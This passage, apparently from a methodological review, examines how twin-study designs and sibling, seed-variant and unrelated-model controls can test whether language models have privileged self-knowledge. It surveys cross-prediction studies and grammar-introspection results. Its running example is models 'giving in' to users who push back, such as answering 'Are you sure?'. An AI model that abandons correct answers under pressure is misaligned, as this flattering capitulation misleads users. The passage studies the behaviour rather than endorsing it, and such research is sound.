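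For fine-tuned siblings, the unshared confounder is whatever was in the further training. Suppose one sibling is trained on extra dialogues in which an assistant gives in to a user and then remarks that it tends to do so. That sibling then gives in more often than the other, and more often says that it does. The difference in reports matches the difference in behaviour, as it would if the models were reading their own states, but the dialogues taught both the behaviour and the reports. The comparison therefore controls for the shared training but not for the further training, which matters most here.

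The outcome may also cause the exposure. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* gives the example of a twin whose developing disease causes weight loss, which can make low weight look dangerous. Comparing identical twins can exaggerate this error because it removes other sources of variation. In a language model, a self-description could shape the behaviour it describes. A model trained to call itself firm might become firmer, and its report would then be accurate without the model having read its own states.

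Bound and Solon (1998), in *Double Trouble*, concluded that twin estimates of the return to schooling are open to the same kind of bias as ordinary estimates. But they argued that if the bias can only push the estimate up, a twin estimate may still help to set a tighter upper bound on the true return. A comparison of sibling models could set an upper bound on self-knowledge in the same way, but only if noise has not pushed the estimate down.

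### How subtraction turns small errors into large ones

The classical twin design counts measurement error as unshared environment, because error makes identical twins' scores differ. Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not error. If the test scores in the example have a reliability of 0.9, error makes up 0.10 of the total variation, which is half of the 0.20 that the formulas assign to the unshared environment.

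The damage to a comparison within pairs is greater. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives a general formula for the reliability of a difference between two measurements. When both have the same reliability and the same spread, it reduces to

reliability of the difference = (reliability − sibling correlation) / (1 − sibling correlation)

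If a measure has a reliability of 0.9 and the observed correlation between siblings is 0.8, the difference between siblings has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. If each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is error, the difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 0.2, which is half the variance of the difference.

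According to Angrist and Krueger (1999), people's reports of their own education have a reliability of about 0.9, which would lower the estimated return to schooling by about 10% in a comparison of unrelated people. The estimate falls much further when economists compare twins, because twins have similar amounts of schooling but make separate mistakes in reporting it.

Gustavson and colleagues measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They simulated families in which the exposure caused the outcome and no shared background confounded the two. With 2,000 pairs, a reliability of 0.9 and an observed correlation of 0.8 between siblings' exposures, a researcher using the conventional 5% threshold would have wrongly found evidence of family confounding about 80% of the time when the outcome was a single question, and about 90% of the time when it was an average of five. When the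 reliability was no higher than the correlation, the siblings did not truly differ in the exposure, so the within-pair effect fell to zero.

A null result from sibling models may reflect imprecise measurement. Suppose that models do read their own states, so that a real difference in how often two siblings give in produces a difference in their reports. If the researcher has measured their behaviour imprecisely, the reports will appear unrelated to it within pairs, and the researcher will wrongly attribute any remaining accuracy to shared training. Training that the siblings don't share causes the opposite error.

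To correct for misreported schooling, Ashenfelter and Krueger (1994), in *Estimates of the Economic Returns to Schooling*, collected several reports of each twin's schooling. They estimated a return of 12 to 16% per year of schooling, higher than the uncorrected figures. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) replied that this correction makes the estimate worse if the twins also differ in ability, because it scales up the whole estimate, including any part that comes from ability.

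Researchers who work with language models have an easier remedy, since they can run many more conversations. Suppose that siblings' true rates of giving in vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A rate estimated from 100 conversations has a sampling error of 5 points, so half of the observed variance is noise. With 10,000 conversations, the error falls to half a point and the noise to about 1% of the variance. However, running more conversations does not help if the questions are a poor test of giving in, and it also makes small effects of unshared training easier to mistake for self-knowledge.

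### Twins who describe themselves and each other

Much of what psychologists know about twins' personalities comes from questionnaires the twins fill in about themselves. Identical twins may give similar answers because they have similar personalities or because they share a way of answering. If a tendency to flatter oneself were heritable, kindness would look heritable in self-reports even if it were not. Sibling models pose much the same problem, since two that both call themselves agreeable may do so because they are agreeable or because they have learned to talk that way.

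Psychologists deal with this by adding reports from people who know the twins. *Knowing your personality is knowing its nature* (Kandler, 2012) examined how far genetic influences on self-reports overlapped with those on peer reports. When peers had more accurate information, the overlap was larger and less of the genetic variation was specific to the self-reports. Kandler concluded that the genetic variation in self-reports reflects real differences in personality, not heritable biases in how people rate themselves. Kandler used outside reports to check what self-reports measure, whereas the 1977 work used observers to check whether people knew more than an outsider did.

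Relying on a single source of reports can also hide similarity between relatives. Studies of personality usually find correlations of 0.15 or less between ordinary siblings. Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues argue in *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction* that using only one method of measurement biases these figures, and that only designs with several methods can solve the problem.

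The choice of rater can greatly change heritability estimates in twin studies. Heritability of ADHD symptoms comes out at about 70 to 80% when the same parent or teacher rates both twins. *Genetics of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* reports that it falls to about 30 to 40% when twins rate themselves or when each twin has a different rater. *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems* explains that when one person rates both twins, the rater's own habits make the twins look more alike and inflate the estimates of heritability and shared environment, while differences between separate raters count as unshared environment.

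Researchers often use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer counts as giving in. Siblings can look too similar if one judge scores both, or too different if each has its own judge. Reber and colleagues found this kind of effect when they changed only the model that extracted the points of disagreement between forecasts. If several judges each score both siblings, researchers can estimate how much the choice of judge affects the results.

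Twins' own personalities also affect how they rate each other. Extraverts, for instance, tend to underestimate how extraverted their co-twins are, and introverts tend to overestimate it. So a twin's inaccurate rating may reflect a personal standard of comparison as well as a lack of information. Similarly, a sibling model that almost always gives in might describe a target as firm even if the target gives in half the time. Asking for a percentage instead of an adjective would reduce this problem, since "firm" has no fixed meaning.

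Agreement between two relatives also doesn't show that they are right. Angrist and Krueger describe a survey in which adult twins separately reported how much education their parents had. The twins' answers correlated 0.86 for fathers and 0.84 for mothers. These correlations probably overstate the answers' reliability, because a parent who misled one twin probably misled the other. Two sibling models that give the same description of a target model may likewise have learned it from the same mistaken source.

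### What an experimenter can set

Researchers use twin designs because they usually can't manipulate the cause they want to study. *Calculating Within-Pair Difference Scores in the Co-twin Control Design* notes that randomised experiments are the gold standard for testing causes, but that practical, methodological or ethical limits often rule them out. A developer who trains language models has much more freedom, because they can choose the starting weights and the data and assign them at random.

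Kristensen and colleagues show that sibling comparisons depend on much the same assumptions as cross-over trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in turn and so acts as their own control. The effects of one treatment must not distort the results of the next, just as one sibling's exposure must not distort the other's outcome. This carry-over problem doesn't arise with a language model, because the researcher can save its weights, train one copy on a set of dialogues, and train another from the same weights without those dialogues. The two copies start out identical, and the researcher knows what made them differ.

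This table arranges the main kinds of siblings by what they share with the target. "Starting weights" are the weights at the point where the two models' training separates. They are random if training separates at the start of pretraining, and already trained if it separates at fine-tuning.

| | Same training data | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights | Second copy; seed variant that differs only in data order | Fine-tuned sibling; distillation pair in which both models start from the same weights |
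| Different starting weights | Seed variant with new starting weights | Unrelated model; distillation pair in which the models start from different weights |

A distillation pair belongs on the right because the student learns from the teacher's outputs rather than from the teacher's training data, although those outputs can carry much of what the teacher learned. An unrelated model taught the same facts as the target is in the lower right corner for everything except those facts.

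If a researcher has a sibling for each combination of same or different starting weights and same or different data, they can run a factorial experiment, which measures the effect of each factor separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sibling with the same weights and data as the target describes it with 74% accuracy. Accuracy is 62% when only the data differ, 70% when only the weights differ, and 58% when both differ. Sharing data then adds 12 points on average, and sharing starting weights adds 4. If the target describes itself with 80% accuracy, it has a 6-point advantage over the closest sibling, and the researcher can see how much of the remaining accuracy came with the data and how much with the weights.

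The experiment can also test the assumption in Falconer's formulas that the two influences add up. In the example they do, because the same data add 12 points whichever weights the sibling started from. If the first score were 82% instead of 74%, the same data would add 20 points to a sibling with the target's starting weights but only 12 to one without them. Such a result would suggest that models that start from those weights learn something extra from the data. The researcher would need several sets of starting weights and several datasets to be confident of this, since one unusual training run could produce the same pattern.

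Even when researchers control a model's starting weights and training data, a dataset that makes the model give in may also teach it to say that it does, and assigning the dataset at random doesn't separate the two effects. Researchers can separate them by training four siblings from the same weights. One receives examples of giving in without any comment on them, another receives only statements that it gives in, a third receives both, and the fourth receives neither. If the sibling that saw only the examples reports the habit more often than the one that saw neither, it did not learn the report from the statements. It might still have inferred the description from the examples, as an outsider with the same examples could.

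Researchers outside the company that trained a model often can't run this kind of experiment, at least not from the start of pretraining. They have to use the siblings that developers have released, which may differ in unpublished ways. Like an economist with a register of twins, they have to find out what caused a difference between two siblings before they interpret it.

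## An unrelated model trained on the same facts as the control

The simplest control is an unrelated model that the researcher fine-tunes on records of the target's behaviour. Few researchers can retrain a commercial model from scratch, but many can fine-tune one through its developer's paid service. If the target still predicts its own behaviour better than this control does, the records alone can't account for the difference.

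### Training an outsider on the target's record

Binder and colleagues introduced this method for language models' predictions of their own behaviour in 2024, and later studies take it as their starting point. They call a model's predictions about itself self-prediction, and another model's predictions about it cross-prediction. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the target many prompts and record its replies. Asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", for instance, it might reply "Togo".
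2. Turn each reply into a question about what the target would do, such as what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The right answer here is "o".
3. Fine-tune the target on these questions and answers.
4. Fine-tune the unrelated model on the same number and mix of questions, with the target's answers.
5. Ask both models about prompts that neither has seen.

The third step slightly changes how the target behaves, so the researchers trained the outsider on the fine-tuned target's replies. This should have given the outsider a small advantage, because the final test used those replies too. The questions are about a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. The models also had to respond without writing out any reasoning first.

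Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of task, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, and choices between making money and treating customers fairly. The test kept the same properties but used six other kinds of task, including sequences of animals, exam questions, and choices between short-term and long-term benefits. For example, a model that had learned to give the second character of a country had to give the second character of an animal.

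| Target | Accuracy about itself before training | Accuracy about itself after training | Accuracy of the trained outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Although GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, a model from Meta, it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself, so a difference in ability can't explain both gaps. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

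Training GPT-4o on more data didn't close the gap. Its accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, somewhat higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison. Using the higher figure would cut Llama's advantage from about 17 points to 13.

The models' uncertainty provides further evidence. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% when asked for the second character of its reply. Training had shown the models only the most likely answer to each question. Even so, for Llama's predictions about animals, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 with self-prediction training, compared with 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Llama's advantage was clear for characters and first words, but not for ethical stances or multiple-choice options.

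Binder and colleagues then tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training data contained no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of the old GPT-4o, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

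The experiment did not include an outside model trained on the same 1,000 replies, so nobody knows how much of the new behaviour such a model could have worked out from them. Binder and colleagues describe the evidence as indirect.

### Where the advantage disappeared

Self-prediction worked only for short replies. Models generally did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a response. This would be expected if the models simulate themselves, since they could simulate a single word but hardly a whole review before writing any of it.

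The researchers also tested whether models could predict when Llama would give in and change its answer after a user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama, after training on its own record, predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's record, reached 76.5%. So an outsider trained on Llama's record could predict when Llama would give in just as well as Llama could. Llama may still have a small amount of self-knowledge that this comparison misses, because GPT-4o is the more capable model.

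The training also did not lead to broader self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. Its one clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on Predict Tokens, a task that closely resembles self-prediction.

### A straight line that predicts itself

A learning system can predict its own outputs better than a different system can, even if it has no self-knowledge. Suppose one program fits a straight line to data, while another copies the value of the nearest known case. The first program has fitted the line *y* = 2*x*. A new straight-line program and a copying program are both trained on its outputs at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then predict its output at *x* = 10. The new straight-line program correctly predicts 20. The copying program predicts 10, the value at *x* = 5.

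The reverse test gives the opposite result. A copying program's outputs rise in steps, which another copying program can reproduce but a straight line cannot. Each kind of program predicts its own kind better, so the crossed self-advantage is positive. Yet neither program has access to another's internal state, and the one that output 20 had not produced the record it was given.

The cause is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise from examples in one way rather than another. A language model's inductive bias comes from its architecture, pretraining text and fine-tuning. No rule determines which animal should follow "sheep, lion, cow", so a model's choice reflects this bias. GPT-4o may have learned from 30,000 examples which countries Llama picks and still predict that Llama will pick the same animals as GPT-4o would.

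Critics have also questioned what the fine-tuning taught. The models may have learned to read "what would be the second character of your response?" as "what is the second character of the next country?" The target would then only have to answer two versions of a question consistently, while the outsider would have to give another model's answer. The wording may have added to the outsider's disadvantage, because its questions also said "your response" when they meant the target's. Binder and colleagues did not expect the wording to stop the outsider from learning, given tens of thousands of examples, and early experiments supported this expectation.

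The researchers answer these objections by noting that models predicted themselves poorly before training, which would be odd if the task were mere rephrasing. This is a weak reply. The untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so part of the improvement after training may reflect greater willingness to answer. The critics would also expect an improvement, since they think training teaches the models how to read the question.

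The researchers also stress that the task takes an extra step, because the model has to get from "Togo" to "o". But models can take such steps without self-knowledge, as when they name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". Any well-informed model can answer that question, but a model can't work out from geography that "Togo" is the right continuation. The target's success therefore depends on something specific to the target, or at least to models like it.

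The outsider's accuracy plateaued, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why it did worse, but a difference in inductive bias still could. A thousand more points between *x* = 1 and *x* = 5 wouldn't help the copying program at *x* = 10. The advantage also appeared on new prompts from the six training tasks, where the outsider had less extrapolating to do, and this matters more than the plateau. The exception was GPT-3.5, which stronger models could predict better than it predicted itself.

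Calibration is better evidence, because a model that had only memorised the records would have no information about the less likely answers. Calibration suggests that the model's prediction comes from the same computation as its reply. But a model that was answering a rephrased question would also be calibrated. If "cat" and "bat" make up 70% of its answers, extracting the second character will produce "a" 70% of the time, even if the model has no separate information about those frequencies. The changed GPT-4o also fits this explanation, because fine-tuning altered the computation behind both its replies and its predictions.

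Finally, the researchers reply that a model that computes its answer and reports that it favours wealth could still learn about itself by doing so. Similarly, people who imagine themselves in the trolley problem, where they can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, may learn something about their values by noticing what they would do. This seems right, although Singh and colleagues would not count it as introspection in the strong sense.

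The rephrasing objection is therefore mostly about what to call the ability. Inductive bias is the more serious problem, because a closely related model with the target's tendencies but not its states might have predicted the target equally well. None of the replies rules this out, since the researchers didn't test such a model. In the 2025 version of the paper, Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a fact may be derivable from the data even if an unrelated model fails to predict it.

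One of their results counts against a broad form of the inductive-bias explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same developer, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, about the same as its accuracy on Llama and far below GPT-4's 49.6% on itself. Sharing a developer evidently wasn't enough for GPT-4o to match GPT-4's accuracy on itself, although these two models may share much less training than seed variants or fine-tuned siblings do.

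### Explanations from other families

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced direct predictions with explanations. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured how far the explanation reduced the predictor's errors:

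normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed 10 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 33%. For the top three models in each of five families, the researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in points |
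|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences, calculated before rounding, are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. An explanation from another model family provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Without any explanation, the five predictors were right between 65% and 79% of the time on average, so even GPT-5's 4.3-point difference is only about one percentage point of accuracy.

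The outside models in this study also had a harder job than Binder's outsiders. They had not studied the target's behaviour, and each had explained only its own answer, which happened to match the target's. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and more time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

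Sonnet's explanation may have described Sonnet accurately. Its failure to describe GPT-5.2 shows that two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and that their explanations reflect the difference. The failure doesn't rule out that Sonnet could have described GPT-5.2 accurately after learning from a few thousand of its decisions.

The study's appendix varies the models and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. With all 18 models, the advantage ranged from 0.8 points for Gemma to 4.4 for GPT-5. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 exchanged explanations, it ranged from 3.4 to 8.9 points and did not grow steadily with more reasoning. But in every variation the substitute explanation came from outside the target's family, so the study can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would explain Claude Sonnet's decisions better than GPT-5.2 does, or as well as Sonnet itself.

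### Outsiders that caught up

*Would this change your answer?* returned to Binder's design but used behaviour that nobody had chosen in advance. In its automated pipeline, CHIVE, an investigator model reads another model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and picks out something unexpected. The investigator then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the investigator renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This result answers the yes-or-no question of whether renaming the parameters would change what Gemma says.

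The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on 23,944 questions of this kind about itself, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions about Qwen. They then trained both models in the same way on questions about Llama. On 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had read the same conversations but had not received this training.

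With that many questions, sampling error could still hide an advantage of two or three points, but hardly one as large as Binder and colleagues found. Fine-tuning might also have made the comparison less clear, because the questions describe the original model and fine-tuning changes that model slightly. To check this, the researchers trained another version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but this version predicted the effects of edits no better.

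*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) collects nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. Some ask whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, and others ask how often a certain feature would appear in its output. Even strong models make simple mistakes on these questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem and predicted that adding a misleading statement would not change their answers. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten.

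Zeng and colleagues measured skill by subtracting the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular question from each model's score. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, but that would count as zero skill. Reinforcement learning raised the overall skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers then asked trained models questions about one another, and found no consistent advantage for a model answering about itself. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B and asked how often an edit would change an answer, they did find an own-model advantage. Zeng and colleagues concluded that success depended at least as much on a model's general ability as on whose behaviour it was predicting. Qwen's lead over Llama may therefore reflect greater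 general ability, and the crossed self-advantage would cancel out that difference.

### Why the results differ

| Comparison | What the models had to predict or explain | What the outsider had to go on | Target's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, short replies | A property of a short reply | Up to 30,000 records of the target | About 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Whether the target would change its answer | Training on the target's record | None |
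| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Reasons for an answer | Only the same question and answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain |
| *Would this change your answer?* | The effect of an edit on a full reply | 23,944 records, plus the original reply | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit would change an answer | Training on the same kind of question | Inconsistent |

The length of the behaviour being predicted probably explains part of the pattern. A model can compute its next word while answering a question about it. To predict the effect of an edit that way, it would have to compute two complete replies, one with the edit and one without, before answering yes or no. If it can't do that, it has to rely on general knowledge of how it behaves, which an unrelated model can learn through training.

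The studies also differ in how arbitrary the tested behaviour is. Binder and colleagues chose tasks that draw varied responses from different models, and many of these tasks, such as continuing a list of animals, have no correct answer. The CHIVE researchers instead filtered out test questions where behaviour changed for no apparent reason, such as when a story's heroine went from Sarah to Anna after a small edit. Private access would help most with these choices, because an outsider has the least chance of guessing them. However, they report that their overall conclusions held without the filters.

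The outsider's predictions also depend on what information it has. In Binder's main test the outsider saw only a prompt, but in the CHIVE test it also read the target's reply to the original prompt. A reply that explains a piece of code often shows what the target has misunderstood. In Zeng's tests, models could write out some reasoning before answering, which helps a capable outsider as much as it helps the target.

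None of this accounts for every result. Belinda Li and colleagues found a self-advantage with the same two models as the CHIVE study, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, when the question was whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. Binder and colleagues had found none on questions of that kind with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn how the target behaves in general before it can use any private signal. Learning the general pattern takes longer when the questions are varied, so 24,000 examples may not have been enough. The second explanation predicts that the self-trained model would gain an advantage with much more data, which can be tested.

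### Access and family resemblance in a single number

A gap between the target and an unrelated model could reflect the target's access to its own states, or just its architecture, pretraining text and fine-tuning. If a researcher also had a close relative of the target and trained it on the same records, the gap would divide into two parts:

target − outsider = (target − relative) + (relative − outsider)

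Each term is a model's accuracy in predicting the target. The second bracket measures how much accuracy the sibling model gains from being related to the target. Only the first bracket can be evidence of access to something only the target has.

In Binder's main comparison, Llama scored 48.5% when predicting its own behavior and GPT-4o scored 31.8% when predicting Llama's, a gap of 16.7 points. That result is equally consistent with a seed variant of Llama scoring 47% or 33% on the same task. If the variant scored 47%, family resemblance would account for 15.2 points of the gap and access for 1.5. If it scored 33%, resemblance would account for 1.2 points and access for 15.5.

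Adding more unrelated models wouldn't settle the matter, since each would lack both the target model's states and a resemblance to it. Crossing the design wouldn't settle it either, as the examples of the straight line and the copying program show. A more capable unrelated model might narrow the gap, but any remaining gap would be just as ambiguous.

A tie with an unrelated model is easier to interpret than a win. If Llama predicts Qwen as well as Qwen does, the two models are about equally able, and the test is large enough, then neither private access nor family resemblance gave Qwen a measurable advantage on those questions. The problem of the two hungry twins is also smaller, because unrelated models are less likely to be in the same state. The CHIVE result is therefore fairly strong evidence that, after that amount of training, the two models had no large private advantage on that task.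 We can infer little from it about short, arbitrary replies, where Binder and colleagues found their effect.

To tell how much of the gap for those replies comes from self-knowledge and how much from shared training, a researcher needs a control that generalises like the target but has different weights. A seed variant, trained the same way from a different random seed, should generalise in nearly the same way. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* applied this idea to models' judgements about grammar, where it could compare models that differ in little besides the seed.

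## Seed variants as the control

If a model describes itself better than its seed variant can describe it, neither shared training nor a shared way of generalising explains the difference. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, included seed variants in a test of whether models can report their own knowledge of English, and found no sign that they can. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because only 1 to 2% of the variants' training was separate.

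### What a seed changes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes seed variants that share the same architecture, collection of documents and training settings. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents. The training program joins the shuffled documents and cuts them into passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so two variants train on the same documents but slightly different passages.

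New starting weights are enough to produce a noticeably different model. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied substantially between seeds even when the data order was fixed. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that changing both the data order and the starting weights increased disagreement between small models by only about 4% compared with changing the starting weights alone. Data order could still have a large effect by itself, since either change may be enough to produce a different model.

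Variants trained separately from the start can differ a lot. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, that means two variants give the same answer about 62% of the time.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that five seed variants gave to possible next words. The variants came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but disagreed much more about rare words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied a wider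 range of sizes and also found that seed variants disagreed less in larger models. In three public families, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by roughly 27 to 37%.

These disagreements make seed variants useful. If one variant prefers "otter" where another prefers "heron", neither can have learned about its own preference from the training text, because both were trained on the same text. A model that correctly reports such a quirk must have got the information some other way. But as models become large enough to answer questions about themselves, their variants have fewer such quirks.

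### The public families

Pretraining is expensive, so most researchers have to use variants that others have released. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes reruns of GPT-2, an early text generator. One of the larger models had a known fault, so the researchers left out its seed at both sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used two more families, DataDecide and Delphi. The OLMo 2 models come from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which publishes its training data and code as well as its models.

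| Family | Parameters | Variants per size | Separate from the start of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | One size, BERT-Base | 25 | Yes |
| GPT-2 reruns | 117 and 345 million | 5 | Yes |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 | Yes |
| DataDecide | 7 million to 1.28 billion | 3 | Yes |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | 3 | No, only in a short final stage |

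Most of these models are too small to answer questions about themselves. On four of the harder multiple-choice tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, every PolyPythia model did no better than guessing. Such a model may fail to describe its own behaviour because it did not understand the question. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also went wrong in training and scored unusually badly, so a target could outperform them without any self-knowledge.

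The larger Delphi models, released in 2026, are more promising, although they trained on at most 160 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 from different seeds but did not release them. An older OLMo model of that size has a separately trained "Twin", but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues class it as a rerun with possible small changes to the recipe, so it isn't strictly a seed variant.

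### Asking models which sentence is better

Song, Hu and Mahowald chose language as their subject because a model's probabilities provide a ground truth. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, and comparing two sentences that differ by one word shows which it prefers. For "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is", the direct measure of preference is

direct preference = log P("… are …") − log P("… is …")

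The researchers then asked the model about the same two sentences. In a typical prompt, they asked which was the better English sentence, listed the two as options 1 and 2, and ended with "My answer is". The prompted preference was the log probability of the number for the first sentence minus that of the number for the second. They averaged it over both orders of the sentences so that a bias toward option 1 would cancel out. If a model can access its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should correlate with its direct preferences across sentence pairs.

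They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For every pair of models, A and B, they calculated the correlation between A's prompted preferences and B's direct preferences, including the cases where A and B were the same model. They sorted the pairs into five types, from most to least closely related:

1. the model and itself
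2. seed variants
3. a pretrained model and its version fine-tuned to follow instructions
4. other models from the same family
5. all other pairs

The grammar test began with 1,048 sentence pairs, 670 from a standard collection called BLiMP and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Many were so easy that every model gave the same answer, so they could not show whether a model matched itself better than another model did. The main analysis therefore used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

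In a further experiment, models chose between two possible last words, such as "base" and "untrained" after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their". The four sets of 1,000 items were sentences from Wikipedia, sentences from news articles published after most of the models' training data ended, nonsense made by replacing each word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, and random strings of words. The nonsense and the random strings have no correct answer, which removes one reason for models to agree.

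The models did well on the grammar questions by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual items. On the 294 pairs, no correlation between prompted and direct preferences exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's prompted preferences did not match its own direct preferences noticeably better than they matched those of related models. The correlation was significantly lower than within a single model only when the two models came from different families, and the difference was just 0.03.

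An appendix repeats the comparison using only the OLMo models, the only ones in the study with seed variants.

| Items | Correlation with the model's own probabilities | Correlation with other OLMo models' probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.134 | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.361 | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.398 | 0.395 | +0.003 |
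| Nonsense | 0.161 | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Song, Hu and Mahowald concluded that prompting draws on real knowledge of language, but that the models have no privileged access to the knowledge that determines their own probabilities.

### Siblings that had barely separated

The paper's main text describes the OLMo variants as different random initialisations of the same model, but its appendix says they differ in data order, and AI2's documentation confirms this. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 7B* lists one long first stage of pretraining followed by three short runs. The training instructions in AI2's *OLMo* code repository show that all three runs start from the last checkpoint (saved copy) of the first stage.

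The 7-billion-parameter variants therefore shared about 3.9 trillion tokens of training and then trained separately on 50 billion, or 1.3% of the total. The 13-billion-parameter variants shared 5 trillion and trained separately on 100 billion, or 2%. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that they did the short runs to produce several models whose weights they could average into a better one. Averaging generally works only when the networks' weights are already close together. The study also included the averaged models, as seed variants of the models that went into them.

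Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement siblings lose by sharing the early part of their training. They trained small models that separated at different points and compared them with models that had been separate throughout. An approximate formula fits the results:

share of disagreement lost = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

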